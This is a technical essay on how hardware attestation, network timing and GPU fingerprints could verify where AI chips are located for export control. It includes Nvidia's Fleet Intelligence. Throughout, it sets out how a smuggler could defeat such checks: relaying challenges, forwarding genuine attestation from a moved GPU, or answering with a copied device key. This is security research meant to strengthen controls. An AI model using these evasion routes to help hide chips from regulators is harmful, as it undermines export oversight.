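Many PCs contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with its own key. As the computer starts, the TPM records a hash for each piece of software. A hash is a short code that changes if the software changes. On request, the TPM signs these hashes together with a fresh random number. The signed report is called a quote, and proving a machine's state this way is generally called attestation.

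In 2008, Parno showed in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* how a genuine quote could mislead a user. Suppose Alice wants to check her laptop, but malicious software on it forwards her request to the attacker's computer. That computer has a real TPM and is running approved software, so it returns a valid quote. Alice thinks the quote describes her laptop and types her password into the infected laptop. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

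The manufacturer's certificate does not help Alice, because it shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM. Disconnecting the laptop from the network doesn't help much either, because the attacker owns the second TPM and could extract its key and give it to the malicious software in advance.

Parno also considered timing the TPM's reply, but the time TPMs of that period took to sign varied a lot and was at least half a second, long enough for light to circle the Earth almost four times. Parno thought the most secure remedy was a new port wired directly to the TPM, and the most practical was to print a hash of the TPM's public key on the computer's case. Both need a person standing next to the computer, so a landmark in another city can't use them.

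A verifier of AI chips that keeps a register of device keys has one advantage over Alice, because it knows which chip should answer and a different H100 cannot answer in its place. But that chip can still answer from the wrong place. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) studies this version of the attack using public kiosks. An attacker replaces a kiosk with an imposter that forwards every challenge to the real kiosk, now elsewhere. The user knows the real kiosk's public key, and the signatures match it.

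### Timing a slow security chip

Fink and colleagues tried to expose the imposter by timing many quotes in a row. The user's smart card sends a challenge, waits for the quote and sends the next challenge, while the TPM timestamps the start and end of the whole run. A relay delays every exchange, so 200 exchanges add 200 times the delay of one. The imposter goes undetected if the total added delay is no larger than the normal variation between runs.

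In the researchers' tests, 200 TPM exchanges took about 149 seconds. After combining the timing variation of the TPM and the smart card, they calculated that an extra 0.82 ms over the whole run would be enough to raise suspicion, and that an attacker would need a 14.8 gigabit per second link to stay below this limit. Spread over the 200 exchanges, 0.82 ms allows a fibre relay of only about 400 m.

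That would be a remarkable result for such a slow chip, but it depends on leaving out much of the variation. The smart card's run times fell into two groups of almost equal size, 0.6 seconds apart, and the calculation used only the larger group. If an honest run can fall into either group, a verifier has to tolerate the extra 0.6 seconds, which would hide about 300 km of relay. Repeating the measurement can make up for slow signing only if the signing time is very steady. Fink and colleagues also timed the TPM and the smart card separately, without timing the complete path, and warned that false alarms were likely.

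### Fresh evidence from the wrong machine

Newer forms of attestation have the same weakness. Intel's SGX, for example, protects a program from the rest of the computer and lets a remote user check that the program started correctly. *ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) describes how malicious software can redirect this check to a machine that the attacker physically controls.

A relay attack can work without compromising the security hardware. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, point out that a security component cannot detect which device it is in or distinguish a relayed request from a direct one. Connecting the verifier to the device by cable does not prevent relaying, because software on the device can forward the request over another connection. Their solution is for a person to touch a fingerprint sensor wired to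 the secure hardware. The fingerprint acts as a challenge that an attacker would find hard to copy to another machine in time. Remote verifiers of data centres cannot use this method because they are not there to touch the sensor.

A fresh random number stops anyone from reusing an old report, but an attacker can still forward the number to a genuine machine and return the new report. In *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, Sardar (2026) found attacks of this kind on systems that combine attestation with an encrypted connection. The client believes its connection ends at the machine described in the report, when it ends at the attacker's. Every implementation that did the attestation during connection set-up was vulnerable, including one from Meta that had passed an extensive security audit. Sardar traces the problem to attaching the report to a server that has not yet proved its identity,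 and knows of no attacks on designs that do the attestation after set-up.

*PRA-TLS* (2026), another attestation protocol, treats freshness and protection against relays as separate requirements, and a location check needs both. The chip's signature on a landmark's random number shows that it signed recently, but only a bound and timed reply can show where the chip was when it signed.

### Linking a processor to its data centre

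Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the design in *Proof of Cloud*, tries to bind two kinds of evidence without measuring distance. It is meant for customers who send secrets to a confidential virtual machine in a cloud data centre. The processor can prove which software the virtual machine is running, but not where the processor is. Its location matters because someone with physical access can defeat the virtual machine's protection with equipment costing less than $1,000.

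DCEA assumes that the attacker controls all the ordinary software on the host and can intercept or replace any message. It also assumes that the attacker cannot touch the hardware in the data centre and that the cloud provider honestly certifies the TPMs in its own servers. A valid quote from one of these TPMs is therefore evidence that a machine is in the provider's building.

In the mix-and-match attack, the virtual machine runs on the attacker's own computer, while the TPM quote comes from a server in the cloud. The processor's report and the quote are both genuine, so a verifier who checks them separately would conclude that the virtual machine is running in the data centre.

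To prevent this, DCEA builds a chain from the virtual machine to the physical TPM. When the server starts, the physical TPM records hashes of the host's software, including a program that acts as a virtual TPM. The virtual TPM's signing key works only if those hashes match approved software. The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key, and the virtual machine puts a hash of the same key in the report that the processor signs. The verifier can then follow the chain from the processor's report to the virtual TPM, the physical TPM and the provider's certificate. It also compares the software hashes that the processor and the virtual TPM recorded.

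*Proof of Cloud* includes a formal proof that DCEA behaves like an ideal processor that can attest that it is in the cloud, even if the attacker controls the host. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware signatures or tamper with the hardware, and that the provider issues its certificates correctly. When the provider also runs the virtual TPM, the link depends on the provider operating it honestly.

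The weakest step of the proof seems to be the claim that a quote relayed from another server must fail because the virtual TPM's key will not work on the attacker's computer or the software hashes will differ. The certified server can still use its own key where it is, and the attacker needs only the resulting quote. The hashes may not differ either, since, according to the paper, two servers running identical software produce identical values. The virtual machine also receives the virtual TPM's public key through the untrusted host, so including a hash of that key doesn't by itself show that the virtual TPM is in the same server. Unless the approved software prevents quotes from leaving the server, the verifier needs a record, signed by the provider, that pairs this specific processor with this TPM. The processor's report already contains a unique hardware number that such a record could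 use.

The check is fairly quick, given that it is made only once per connection. Over 500 runs, a quote took about 0.55 seconds from a physical TPM and 0.3 seconds from a virtual one. The processor's report took about 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud, and comparing the records took 0.2 seconds. The researchers put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. On a local server the processor's report alone took 1.1 seconds, so a complete check with a physical TPM might take nearly two seconds if the steps ran one after another.

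None of this is fast enough to bound distance, since a reply slower than 200 ms could have come from anywhere on Earth. Physical TPMs' response times also vary more from one quote to the next, partly because the TPMs include protections against timing attacks.

For AI chips, the larger difficulty is that DCEA relies on the data centre being a neutral party, with more to lose from a damaged reputation than it could gain by cheating. In a smuggling case, the data centre's operator may be hiding the chips. DCEA also links a processor to a TPM but leaves out any GPU, so a verifier would still need to bind the GPU to the processor.

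### Certificates that say who keeps a machine

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) supplies the kind of record that DCEA seems to need, without using a TPM. An organisation reads the unique number of each processor it manages and signs a certificate for that number. The verifier checks the processor's attestation and confirms that it contains the same number as the certificate. An attestation from another machine would contain a different number and fail the check. In tests on Google and Microsoft cloud machines, the extra check took about 5 ms.

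This binds the processor to an organisation, and to a place only if the organisation keeps the processor where it promised. Sakurai's design lets the organisation revoke a certificate when it sells a machine, but a dishonest owner could ship a chip abroad and leave the certificate in force. An export regulator would want someone other than the owner to issue the certificates. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai describes, comes closer to this. Its members keep a shared register of processors and their physical locations, and may require someone to witness a machine in person or fit it with a tamper-evident radio tag. Adding a machine takes a majority vote. This process is burdensome, but it gives the register evidence that doesn't come only from the owner.

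Another approach puts the location and the machine's identity in a single signed statement. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, propose a format in which one TPM quote covers the location claim, the time, a fresh random number and the TPM's own public key. Attaching an old location to a new quote would then break the signature.

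The signature shows that the TPM approved the combination, but in this proposal the location itself comes from a satellite receiver or a mobile network. A separate management system has to ensure that the sensor is trustworthy. A TPM in Shanghai that accepts data from a sensor in Tokyo will sign a false location. The draft leaves defences against relays and the details of proximity checks to later documents.

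### What the B200 measurements located

The topology certificates of Alpay and Alpay combine network timing with a physical fingerprint of the GPU. They are for customers renting a GPU that offers no attestation, so there is no device key to rely on. The customer runs a program that measures how long different parts of the GPU take to read different regions of memory. The measurements form a map of delays that reflects small differences in the chip's internal layout. The customer records this map at the start and compares later measurements with it.

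The map was stable. Over six hours at full load on an Nvidia RTX 5090, the typical delay varied by 0.09 clock cycles, while an average read took about 350. The evidence that the map identifies an individual chip is weaker. Alpay and Alpay compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000 and assigned all 358 sets of measurements to the right GPU. But each set came from one of the processing units inside those two GPUs, so the test compared only two chips, of different models. A smuggler would more likely swap a chip for another of the same model, such as one B200 for another. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others for the claim that chips of the same model differ enough to tell apart.

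They acknowledge that network timing alone is vulnerable to relays, but argue that the fingerprint "closes that gap" because a proxy cannot reproduce the registered GPU's map. This is a good answer to one kind of substitution, in which a different GPU in a permitted country runs the fingerprint program, because its map should not match the registered one.

The paper does not address the case where a front machine answers the timing probes while the registered GPU runs the fingerprint program elsewhere. For the B200, the 169 measurement devices timed connections to an open network port. An ordinary computer can accept such a connection without a GPU, so the 79 km disc and the 44 km placement apply to whichever machine answered on that port.

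The fingerprint adds no information about distance. The program counts the GPU's own clock cycles while it reads the GPU's memory, so the cable between the GPU and the host doesn't affect the count. A B200 moved from Tokyo to Shanghai would produce the same map. If the host in Tokyo forwarded the program to the GPU in Shanghai and returned the results, the network timings would place the host in Tokyo and the map would correctly identify the GPU.

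The certificate joins the two results with hashes. A hash lets a verifier detect whether anyone has changed the data since the certificate was made, but it doesn't show whether the data came from one machine or two. In this design, the location data and the GPU measurements have separate hashes, so either can change without affecting the other. The GPU also doesn't sign the hash, which would at least show that it had taken part.

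Timing the fingerprint program would not reliably reveal a relay. A full set of memory measurements on the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, so a small change in running time could hide a long relay, as with Tee and Happel's fingerprint. A relay from Tokyo to Shanghai adds 17.6 ms, only 0.7% of the total.

The experiment therefore shows that a machine connected with the rented B200 was near the claimed data centre. The B200 itself was very probably there too, because rented GPUs normally sit in the server that the customer connects to, and nobody in this case had an obvious reason to arrange otherwise. But this inference relies on usual cloud practice, which a smuggler would not follow. Alpay and Alpay say elsewhere in the paper that the certificate checks location "for cooperative hosts", which is a fairer description of the result.

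The timings for the machine in Sofia could not exclude Reykjavik, so the researchers turned to records showing that its internet address belonged to a Bulgarian network. Like the timings, those records describe the host's connection and not the GPU.

### Making the chip part of the timed reply

The general remedy is to make the timed reply depend on whatever identifies the chip. If the landmark could receive the same reply just as quickly with the chip unplugged, the measurement has not located the chip. The B200 measurements fail this test because the network port could have accepted the connections without the GPU. A challenge that only the accelerator can answer would pass.

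A GPU without a usable key would need a physical property that it can measure quickly in response to a fresh challenge. The memory delays may be quick enough to measure. One read on the RTX 5090 takes about 0.14 microseconds, so 1,000 consecutive reads would take 0.14 ms and add only 14 km to the radius of the disc. The landmark could choose at random which parts of the chip to measure, and the GPU would have to return those delays at once.

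The RTX 5090's map is small and does not change. It has 5,440 numbers, 32 for each of the GPU's 170 processing units. A host that had recorded them could look up the answers, add a little random variation and reply without the GPU. A physical property can prove a GPU's identity only if nobody can record it in advance or calculate it on another machine.

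## When a copy of the chip's key answers from a permitted country

A device key identifies a chip only while no other machine has a copy. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to an Nvidia GPU might be able to extract its key, because Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features to withstand advanced physical attacks.

Suppose the owner of the chip in Shanghai has a copy of its key on an ordinary server in Tokyo. The landmark in Osaka sends a fresh challenge to the server, which signs it and replies without contacting the chip. The signature is valid, and the reply takes about as long as one from a chip actually in Tokyo, so the disc excludes China. The server never needs the chip again because it has the device key, whereas an owner who lends a host only a session key needs the chip's help to set up each new session.

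A landmark in Tokyo would not help. If the server answers it within 0.8 ms, the verifier correctly concludes that the server is within 80 km of the landmark. More landmarks would locate the server more precisely but give no information about the chip in Shanghai.

Tightening the time limit doesn't help. A server processor can probably sign with the copied key at least as fast as the GPU, so it can meet any limit that an honest GPU can meet. If the verifier compares replies with the chip's usual reply time, the server can wait a little before answering. The statistical tests in 5G CATS are meant to detect the extra delay from a relay, which is absent here because the server answers the verifier itself.

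Every chip has its own key, so the owner has to copy the key of each chip it hides, but one server can hold all the copies.

### Two accomplices on a line

Redesigning the message exchange can't solve this problem. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that no exchange of ordinary, non-quantum messages can verify a position if cooperating attackers know everything an honest device would know.

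Suppose two landmarks are 1,200 km apart and a device claims to be halfway between them. Each landmark sends half of a challenge, timed so that both halves reach the midpoint together. The device must combine the halves, sign the result and reply to both landmarks at once. This seems to require the device to be at the midpoint, since that is where the halves meet.

Now suppose nobody is at the midpoint, but two accomplices with copies of the device key are 150 km from it, one on each side. Signals travel at 300 km per ms, and calculations take no time.

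| Time | Honest device at the midpoint | Two accomplices, 150 km either side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 ms | The landmarks send their halves | The landmarks send their halves |
| 1.5 ms | Nothing has arrived yet | Each accomplice receives one half, keeps a copy and forwards it to the other |
| 2 ms | The device has both halves and replies | The forwarded halves are still travelling |
| 2.5 ms | The replies are travelling | Each accomplice has both halves and replies to its nearer landmark |
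| 4 ms | Both landmarks receive the reply | Both landmarks receive the reply |

The two cases are indistinguishable at the landmarks. Each accomplice has the whole challenge half a millisecond later than the honest device would, but its answer takes half a millisecond less to reach the landmark. In a protocol with many rounds, the accomplices agree on any random choices in advance, and both run the honest device's program half a millisecond late.

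The general proof places one accomplice per landmark, on the straight line between that landmark and the claimed position. All the accomplices are the same distance from the claimed position, and each delays its messages just long enough for all the accomplices to have the same information at the same moment. An attacker therefore needs at most n accomplices to defeat a network of n landmarks. They don't have to be close to the claimed position, as long as they are closer to it than any landmark is.

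A copied key doesn't break any individual distance bound, because each landmark gets its reply from a machine that really is close enough to answer. But the verifier can no longer combine the bounds to locate the chip. In the Singapore example, the overlap of the two discs located the chip only because the same device had answered both landmarks. With two copies of the key, one machine near Singapore and another near Kuala Lumpur could each answer, and neither would need to be in the overlap. A verifier who used several landmarks to confine replies to one inspected building would have the same problem, since machines outside the building could answer as if they were inside.

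### What the proof assumes

The accomplices must intercept the challenges, copy them, and exchange messages secretly at the same speed as the landmarks' signals. They must also calculate as quickly as the honest device. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the accomplices perform only the calculations that the honest device would perform.

The attack's most important assumption is that the accomplices know everything the honest device knows. Chandran and colleagues studied systems in which a device's position is its only credential, so the device holds no secret. They note that the attack would fail if the device kept a secret in tamper-proof hardware that nobody could clone. *Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data* (Kent, 2010) showed that a position check can stay secure indefinitely if the device can keep ordinary data secret from the attacker. A chip whose key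 has not been copied meets this condition, which is why timing can catch a relay. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that leaked keys or cloned devices make false positions possible again.

Chandran and colleagues also found a protocol that works without a secret if attackers have limited storage. One landmark broadcasts a very long random string, and another sends a short key needed to calculate the answer from it. The two arrive together only at the claimed position. An accomplice who sees the string earlier doesn't yet have the key and can't store enough of the string to calculate the answer later. In *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010), Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues consider this storage limit hard to justify in practice.

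Quantum position verification puts part of the challenge into quantum states. Accomplices can't copy these states, so they can't both keep that part and forward it. Buhrman and colleagues proved that accomplices can still break any such scheme if they share enough entanglement (linked quantum states prepared in advance). However, *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026) presents a scheme that needs far more quantum storage to attack than to use.

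Neither remedy would expose the server in Tokyo. Both confirm that some machine is at the claimed position, and the server is.

### Identifying a chip by its imperfections

Tee and Happel propose identifying the GPU by small physical differences left by manufacturing, so that a copied key would be useless. Engineers call a measurement of such differences a physical unclonable function (PUF) if the differences are too small to reproduce deliberately.

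Before a GPU is sold, the manufacturer runs a fingerprinting program on it with many random numbers, called seeds, and records the resulting fingerprints. After the sale, a landmark sends the GPU one of those seeds, and the GPU runs the program and returns the fingerprint. The landmark accepts it if it arrives in time and is close enough to the recorded one. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so an old answer can't be reused for a new seed.

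The program makes the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, which shows how many others got there first. Small differences between chips affect the order. The seed determines which thread (one of the many small tasks a unit can run) in each unit takes part and how long it waits before starting, and both change from round to round. The results of many rounds make up the fingerprint. Tee and Happel adapted the race from earlier work by Hohentanner and colleagues and improved it by trial and error, because Nvidia does not publish enough about its chips for anyone to design such a program from first principles.

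They tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s. Each GPU ran it ten times with each of two seeds, giving 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. Eight of every ten runs served as the registered record and the other two as later checks. Matching a single check run to the closest record identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match of two check runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In another test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

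This is good evidence that H200s differ measurably from one another, but the test only matched each fingerprint to the closest of 24 records. A landmark has to check whether a fingerprint is close enough to the record of the chip that should be answering. Tee and Happel don't report how often a given cut-off would reject the right GPU or accept a wrong one. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally differed a lot, so a strict cut-off would reject some genuine chips. A looser one would help an owner with hundreds of other H200s in Tokyo, who could look for the one most similar to the missing chip.

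A difficult calculation can't replace the physical measurement. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes timing a GPU on tasks such as large matrix multiplications, whose answers the verifier can check. An ordinary server would be too slow to pass, but another GPU of the same model would give the same answer in about the same time. The method could still make cheating harder, because one GPU in Tokyo couldn't do the work of hundreds if the verifier challenged every registered GPU at once. But the hidden GPUs could do their own calculations in Shanghai and send the answers through Tokyo, if the calculations took long enough to hide the relay's delay.

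### Storing the answers in advance

A landmark can use each seed only once, because the owner can save the answer, so the manufacturer must record enough seeds for the chip's whole working life. If each seed takes eight runs, as in the experiment, registering it takes about 23 seconds. Daily checks for five years would require 1,825 seeds and about 12 hours of registration per chip. Hourly checks would require about 12 days of registration, and checks every minute would require nearly two years.

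An owner can't realistically collect the answers to every possible seed. The simplified listing in Tee and Happel's paper takes an ordinary integer seed. If the seed has 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, and one chip would need almost 400 years to run them all. But an owner who learned which 1,825 seeds the manufacturer had registered could run those in about an hour and a half, store the results in Tokyo and ship the chip to Shanghai.

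A thief who stole the manufacturer's fingerprint records wouldn't need access to the chip, because the verifier checks responses against records that contain the correct answers. With signatures, the landmark stores only a public key, which nobody can use to answer a challenge. Fingerprints remove the need for a secret inside the chip, but they require a very large database to stay secret for years, probably while landmarks in several countries are using it.

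### Predicting an answer

An owner who doesn't know the registered seeds can still run the program on other seeds. At 2.9 seconds per run, one chip produces almost 30,000 examples a day. The scheme fails if the owner can use those examples to build a model that predicts the chip's answer to a new seed. Tee and Happel acknowledge this and say ruling it out would probably take repeated attempts to break the program, followed by improvements. They haven't yet made such attempts.

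Research on a different fingerprint gives some reason for concern. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured how long each of a GPU's 142 processing units took to read from 256 places in the GPU's cache, a fast memory on the chip. A model with one number for each unit and one for each place explained 87% of the variation, and adding a second number for each raised this to 98%. About 800 numbers therefore reproduce most of the variation in more than 36,000 measurements.

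The finishing order in a race for a shared counter presumably depends partly on the same internal distances. If it depends mostly on them, a program given the chip's delays and the seed's waiting times could predict much of the order, and would have 2.9 seconds to do so. But Alpay and Başaran measured one unit at a time to prevent interference, whereas the units in Tee and Happel's race compete, so close finishes may depend on effects that are much harder to model. The L40 result makes prediction worth testing, but doesn't show that it would work on an H200.

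Alpay and Başaran also provide some of the evidence that Alpay and Alpay lacked about GPUs of the same model. They compared two L40s whose average delays differed by only 0.28 clock cycles, and a classifier told them apart every time. The typical difference between the two maps was 12.4 cycles, while measurement noise was less than 0.01. However, they tested only one pair, and the two GPUs were running different driver versions.

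Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who learned to imitate one might still fail the next. This could work, but a landmark can't check the result of a new program unless it has a trusted record of that program's result from the same chip. The manufacturer would have to run all the programs before selling each chip and keep the unused ones secret. Chips already in use have no such records.

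According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), which describes a fingerprint for ordinary processors, hardware fingerprints are inherently less secure than dedicated hardware for storing secrets, but much cheaper and easier to use at scale. For AI chips, a fingerprint therefore looks more useful as a second check alongside a well-protected key than as a replacement for that key.

### Heat and age

Tee and Happel did not test whether their fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes or years of use, all of which a chip in a data centre will experience. The closest evidence is again from delay maps. Alpay and Başaran found that the maps of an L40 and an RTX 5090 shifted by less than 0.4 cycles after an hour at full load, and the map of the RTX 5090 that Alpay and Alpay ran for six hours was similarly steady. These results suggest that ordinary heating has little effect on a delay map. They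 don't show how a map changes over five years, or whether the order of a race is equally stable.

If fingerprints drift, the verifier has to either accept looser matches, which makes imitation easier, or record new fingerprints after the sale. Recording them over the internet would be risky, because an owner could register a different GPU under the old identity. Tee and Happel suggest modelling the drift or registering each chip under a range of conditions. Testing each seed at three temperatures would triple the registration time.

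### How much distance 2.9 seconds can hide

Even an unpredictable fingerprint would have to be timed, because a relay could send the seed to the real chip in Shanghai and return the correct result. The landmark has to subtract the program's expected running time from the measured delay, and the distance bound has to allow for any variation in that time. Without the subtraction, a running time of 2.9 seconds at 100 km per millisecond would give a radius of 290,000 km, which is too large to exclude anywhere on Earth.

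Tee and Happel identify this problem but don't report how much the running time varied. The hideable distance would be:

| Gap between the fastest run and the slowest accepted one | In milliseconds | Hideable distance in fibre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% of the running time | 0.29 ms | 29 km |
| 0.1% | 2.9 ms | 290 km |
| 1% | 29 ms | 2,900 km |
| 5% | 145 ms | 14,500 km |

A relay from Tokyo to Shanghai adds 17.6 ms, or about 0.6% of the running time. The verifier could catch it on every attempt only if running times on all honest GPUs stayed within 0.6% of one another, whatever the temperature or clock speed. Matching the 260 km that Rajaraman and colleagues estimated for 5G CATS would require running times within about 0.09% of one another.

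The verifier could repeat the test and use the fastest result, but each repetition takes another 2.9 seconds of the GPU's time. A shorter program would help more. If a program with a thousandth as many rounds took a thousandth of the time, a 1% variation in its running time would hide only about 3 km. But the shorter program would collect far less information about the chip, and Tee and Happel don't report how accuracy changes with the number of rounds.

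Another option is to time a quick signature and request the fingerprint separately, without a time limit. But the check would again lack binding, because the server in Tokyo could sign with its copied key while the chip in Shanghai provided the fingerprint.

### One identity in two places

A verifier can sometimes detect a copied key without fingerprints. Suppose landmarks in Tokyo and Seoul challenge the same registered chip a few minutes apart, and each receives a valid reply within 1 ms. Even if the signals traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, each reply must have come from within 150 km of its landmark. The cities are more than 1,100 km apart, and a GPU can't travel between them in a few minutes, so at least two machines must be using the key.

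Only fast replies can prove that the key is in two places. If the chip in Shanghai answered the Seoul landmark over a slow internet route, the disc of possible locations could include Tokyo, where the copy is, so the timings would be consistent with a single chip. The chip's network address might look suspicious, but a relay could hide it.

The verifier could also require each reply to include a running count of the signatures the key has produced. If the chip and the server both answered without coordinating, their counts would soon conflict. This would catch a careless owner, but the owner controls both machines and can keep the counts consistent.

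All these signs depend on the real chip using its key, and it has little need to. A GPU can train a model without signing anything. It would need the key to prove its identity to a customer using confidential computing, but the owner can choose not to offer that service. If the chip in Shanghai never uses its key, the verifier sees one identity answering from one permitted place, just as it would if the owner were honest.

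A chip that needs regular leases to keep running, as in 5G CATS, has to keep communicating. But the server could answer the timed challenges, receive the leases and forward them to Shanghai, since a lease can safely arrive a few milliseconds late. The verifier might prevent this by making each lease valid only for a session key generated inside the chip. The chip would then reject a lease from any session the server had set up, and if the chip set up the session itself, the server wouldn't know the session key, so the timed replies would have to come from Shanghai. This defence would fail if an owner who could copy the device key could also read session keys or disable the circuit that enforces the leases. Nobody appears to have tested such a design.

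An inspector could find a silent substitution by visiting the registered site and checking whether the GPU is there. Serial numbers aren't enough to identify it, as the replica servers in the US indictment illustrate, and neither is a signature if another machine may hold the key. Identifying the GPU on site may be the best use for Tee and Happel's fingerprint. An inspector beside the server doesn't need to measure distance, so a running time of 2.9 seconds, or even a minute, wouldn't matter. The inspector would first have to disconnect the server from every network so that it couldn't pass the seed to a GPU somewhere else.

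## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Inspectors can visit only a few sites, so regulators also want remote checks. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring GPUs. Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, whereas most other location checks for AI chips are still proposals, simulations or small trials.

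Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). It applies only to neoclouds, so it would not cover an ordinary company in Tokyo that bought a few chips and resold them to a buyer in Shanghai.

In December 2025, Nvidia initially presented the software as an opt-in service that customers would install to track power use, temperature and faults, rather than as a smuggling control, and stated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

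### What the software measures and signs

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on the host. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the agent reads data from the GPU through the driver and Nvidia's management software, then sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It reports clock speeds, power, temperature, memory and errors, and details of the host's processor, disks and network. By default it sends health data every minute and an inventory every hour. Nvidia's *Configuration* lists the monitoring components that an operator can turn on or off, and none of them measures location.

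The GPU proves its identity separately, by default once a day. Nvidia says the agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent also stores an address for obtaining a nonce, or fresh random number. The nonce presumably stops an operator from resubmitting old evidence.

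Only Nvidia's Blackwell and newer GPUs provide this daily proof. Nvidia's *DEB Installation* specifies that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, runs the software without attestation. A later version added support for the Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations. Without attestation, the service has to rely on the GPU identity that the host's software reports. Nvidia's announcement does not break down the 100,000 GPUs by generation, so it is unclear how many of them provide signed proof.

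### Where the location comes from

The best public account of how the software uses delay comes from news reports. An Nvidia official described the method in a December 2025 Reuters story, which Hong Kong's The Standard carried as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to give a sense of a chip's location, about as accurately as other internet services can. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also reports that the system uses latency, along with other data from the servers, to assess whether chips are where they should be.

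Nvidia's guides to installing, configuring and running the agent describe no such measurement. The *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list a latency metric, but it concerns the flow of machine data into Nvidia's systems. They also list one location field for machines and another for compute zones (groups of machines at the same site), but don't explain how the service fills them in.

At least some of the location information comes from the operator. In an earlier version, users created the compute zones and assigned machines to them, as Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes. The agent now manages the zones, but the operator can still enter a zone name when enrolling a machine, so a zone called "Tokyo" may show only what the operator typed.

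An outsider would need to know several things to judge the timing: where Nvidia's servers are, how the service converts delay into distance, how slow a reply it accepts and, most importantly, whether the host or the GPU produces the timed reply. The comparison with other internet services suggests that Nvidia estimates a likely position rather than calculating a strict distance bound. If so, an operator could shift the estimate by delaying some replies, as Gill and colleagues showed for other estimation methods.

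### How it would handle the four arrangements

Nvidia's public documentation does not show that Fleet Intelligence catches any of the four ways around a timing check.

| Arrangement | What the documentation shows | What the verifier would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long relay, such as Tokyo to Shanghai | Does not say | A time limit based on the distance to restricted territory |
| Short relay that fits inside the tolerance | Does not say | A known tolerance and repeated measurements |
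| Host answers while the GPU is elsewhere | Does not say for Blackwell and newer; no safeguard for older GPUs | A timed reply that only the GPU can produce |
| Another machine answers with a copied key | No safeguard beyond the signature itself | A key that cannot leave the chip, or an inspection |

A relay from Tokyo to Shanghai would add at least 17.6 ms to any reply that came from Shanghai. The service could detect this extra delay if it enforced a suitable limit on reply time. But Nvidia lets operators send the agent's traffic through a proxy, since many data centres do not connect their servers directly to the internet. Honest customers will therefore use proxies too, so the service can't treat a proxy as evidence of smuggling.

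With a proxy in the path, the measured delay also depends on which step the service times. An ordinary web proxy sets up the basic connection itself, so if Nvidia timed only that step, it would measure the distance to the proxy. Timing an encrypted exchange with the agent would also include the trip between the proxy and the agent.

The frequent reports could help detect a short relay. One message a minute gives 1,440 chances a day to measure delay, almost four times as many as 5G CATS typically needed to flag a 100 km relay. Delay varies much more with ordinary internet routes and host software than it did over the simulated radio link, but Nvidia could still learn each site's usual delay and look for a sudden rise. This method would not detect that a chip had been moved if its owner moved it before enrolling it.

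The documentation is more informative about a setup in which the host and its GPU are in different countries. The agent runs on the host, so timing its messages can at best locate the host. On a Blackwell GPU, the signed evidence reaches Nvidia through the same agent, and the guides mention no time limit for it. A host in Tokyo could therefore obtain genuine evidence from a GPU in Shanghai and forward it, while the host's own messages arrived from Tokyo with normal delays. Nvidia would then have a valid identity from the GPU and a plausible location from the host.

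Nvidia might also time the attestation, but a complete check can take around 30 seconds, and even small variations in that time would hide the delay added by a relay between any two places on Earth. The attacker's task is simpler with a Hopper GPU because it requires no signed evidence from Shanghai. The host's software only has to report that the GPU is present.

Someone with a copied key could produce evidence that passes by signing the measurements that Nvidia expects. The service could flag a GPU identity that appeared on two machines at once, but the release notes list no such alert. One version fixed a bug that showed duplicate serial numbers for Nvidia's GB200, so before the fix, an alert based on serial numbers could have flagged legitimate fleets.

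### Software under the operator's control

The operator can switch off the daily attestation, disable individual monitoring components or remove a machine from the service. These options are reasonable in a maintenance tool, whose user wants accurate readings and has no reason to fake them, but in an export audit the operator may be the one under suspicion.

Nvidia has made the agent open source, so outsiders can check what data it collects, but a dishonest operator could also modify it to send false reports. The GPU's signature would not reveal the change, because it covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, not the agent that forwards the evidence. The part of the system that works out the location probably runs on Nvidia's servers, in which case outsiders can't inspect it.

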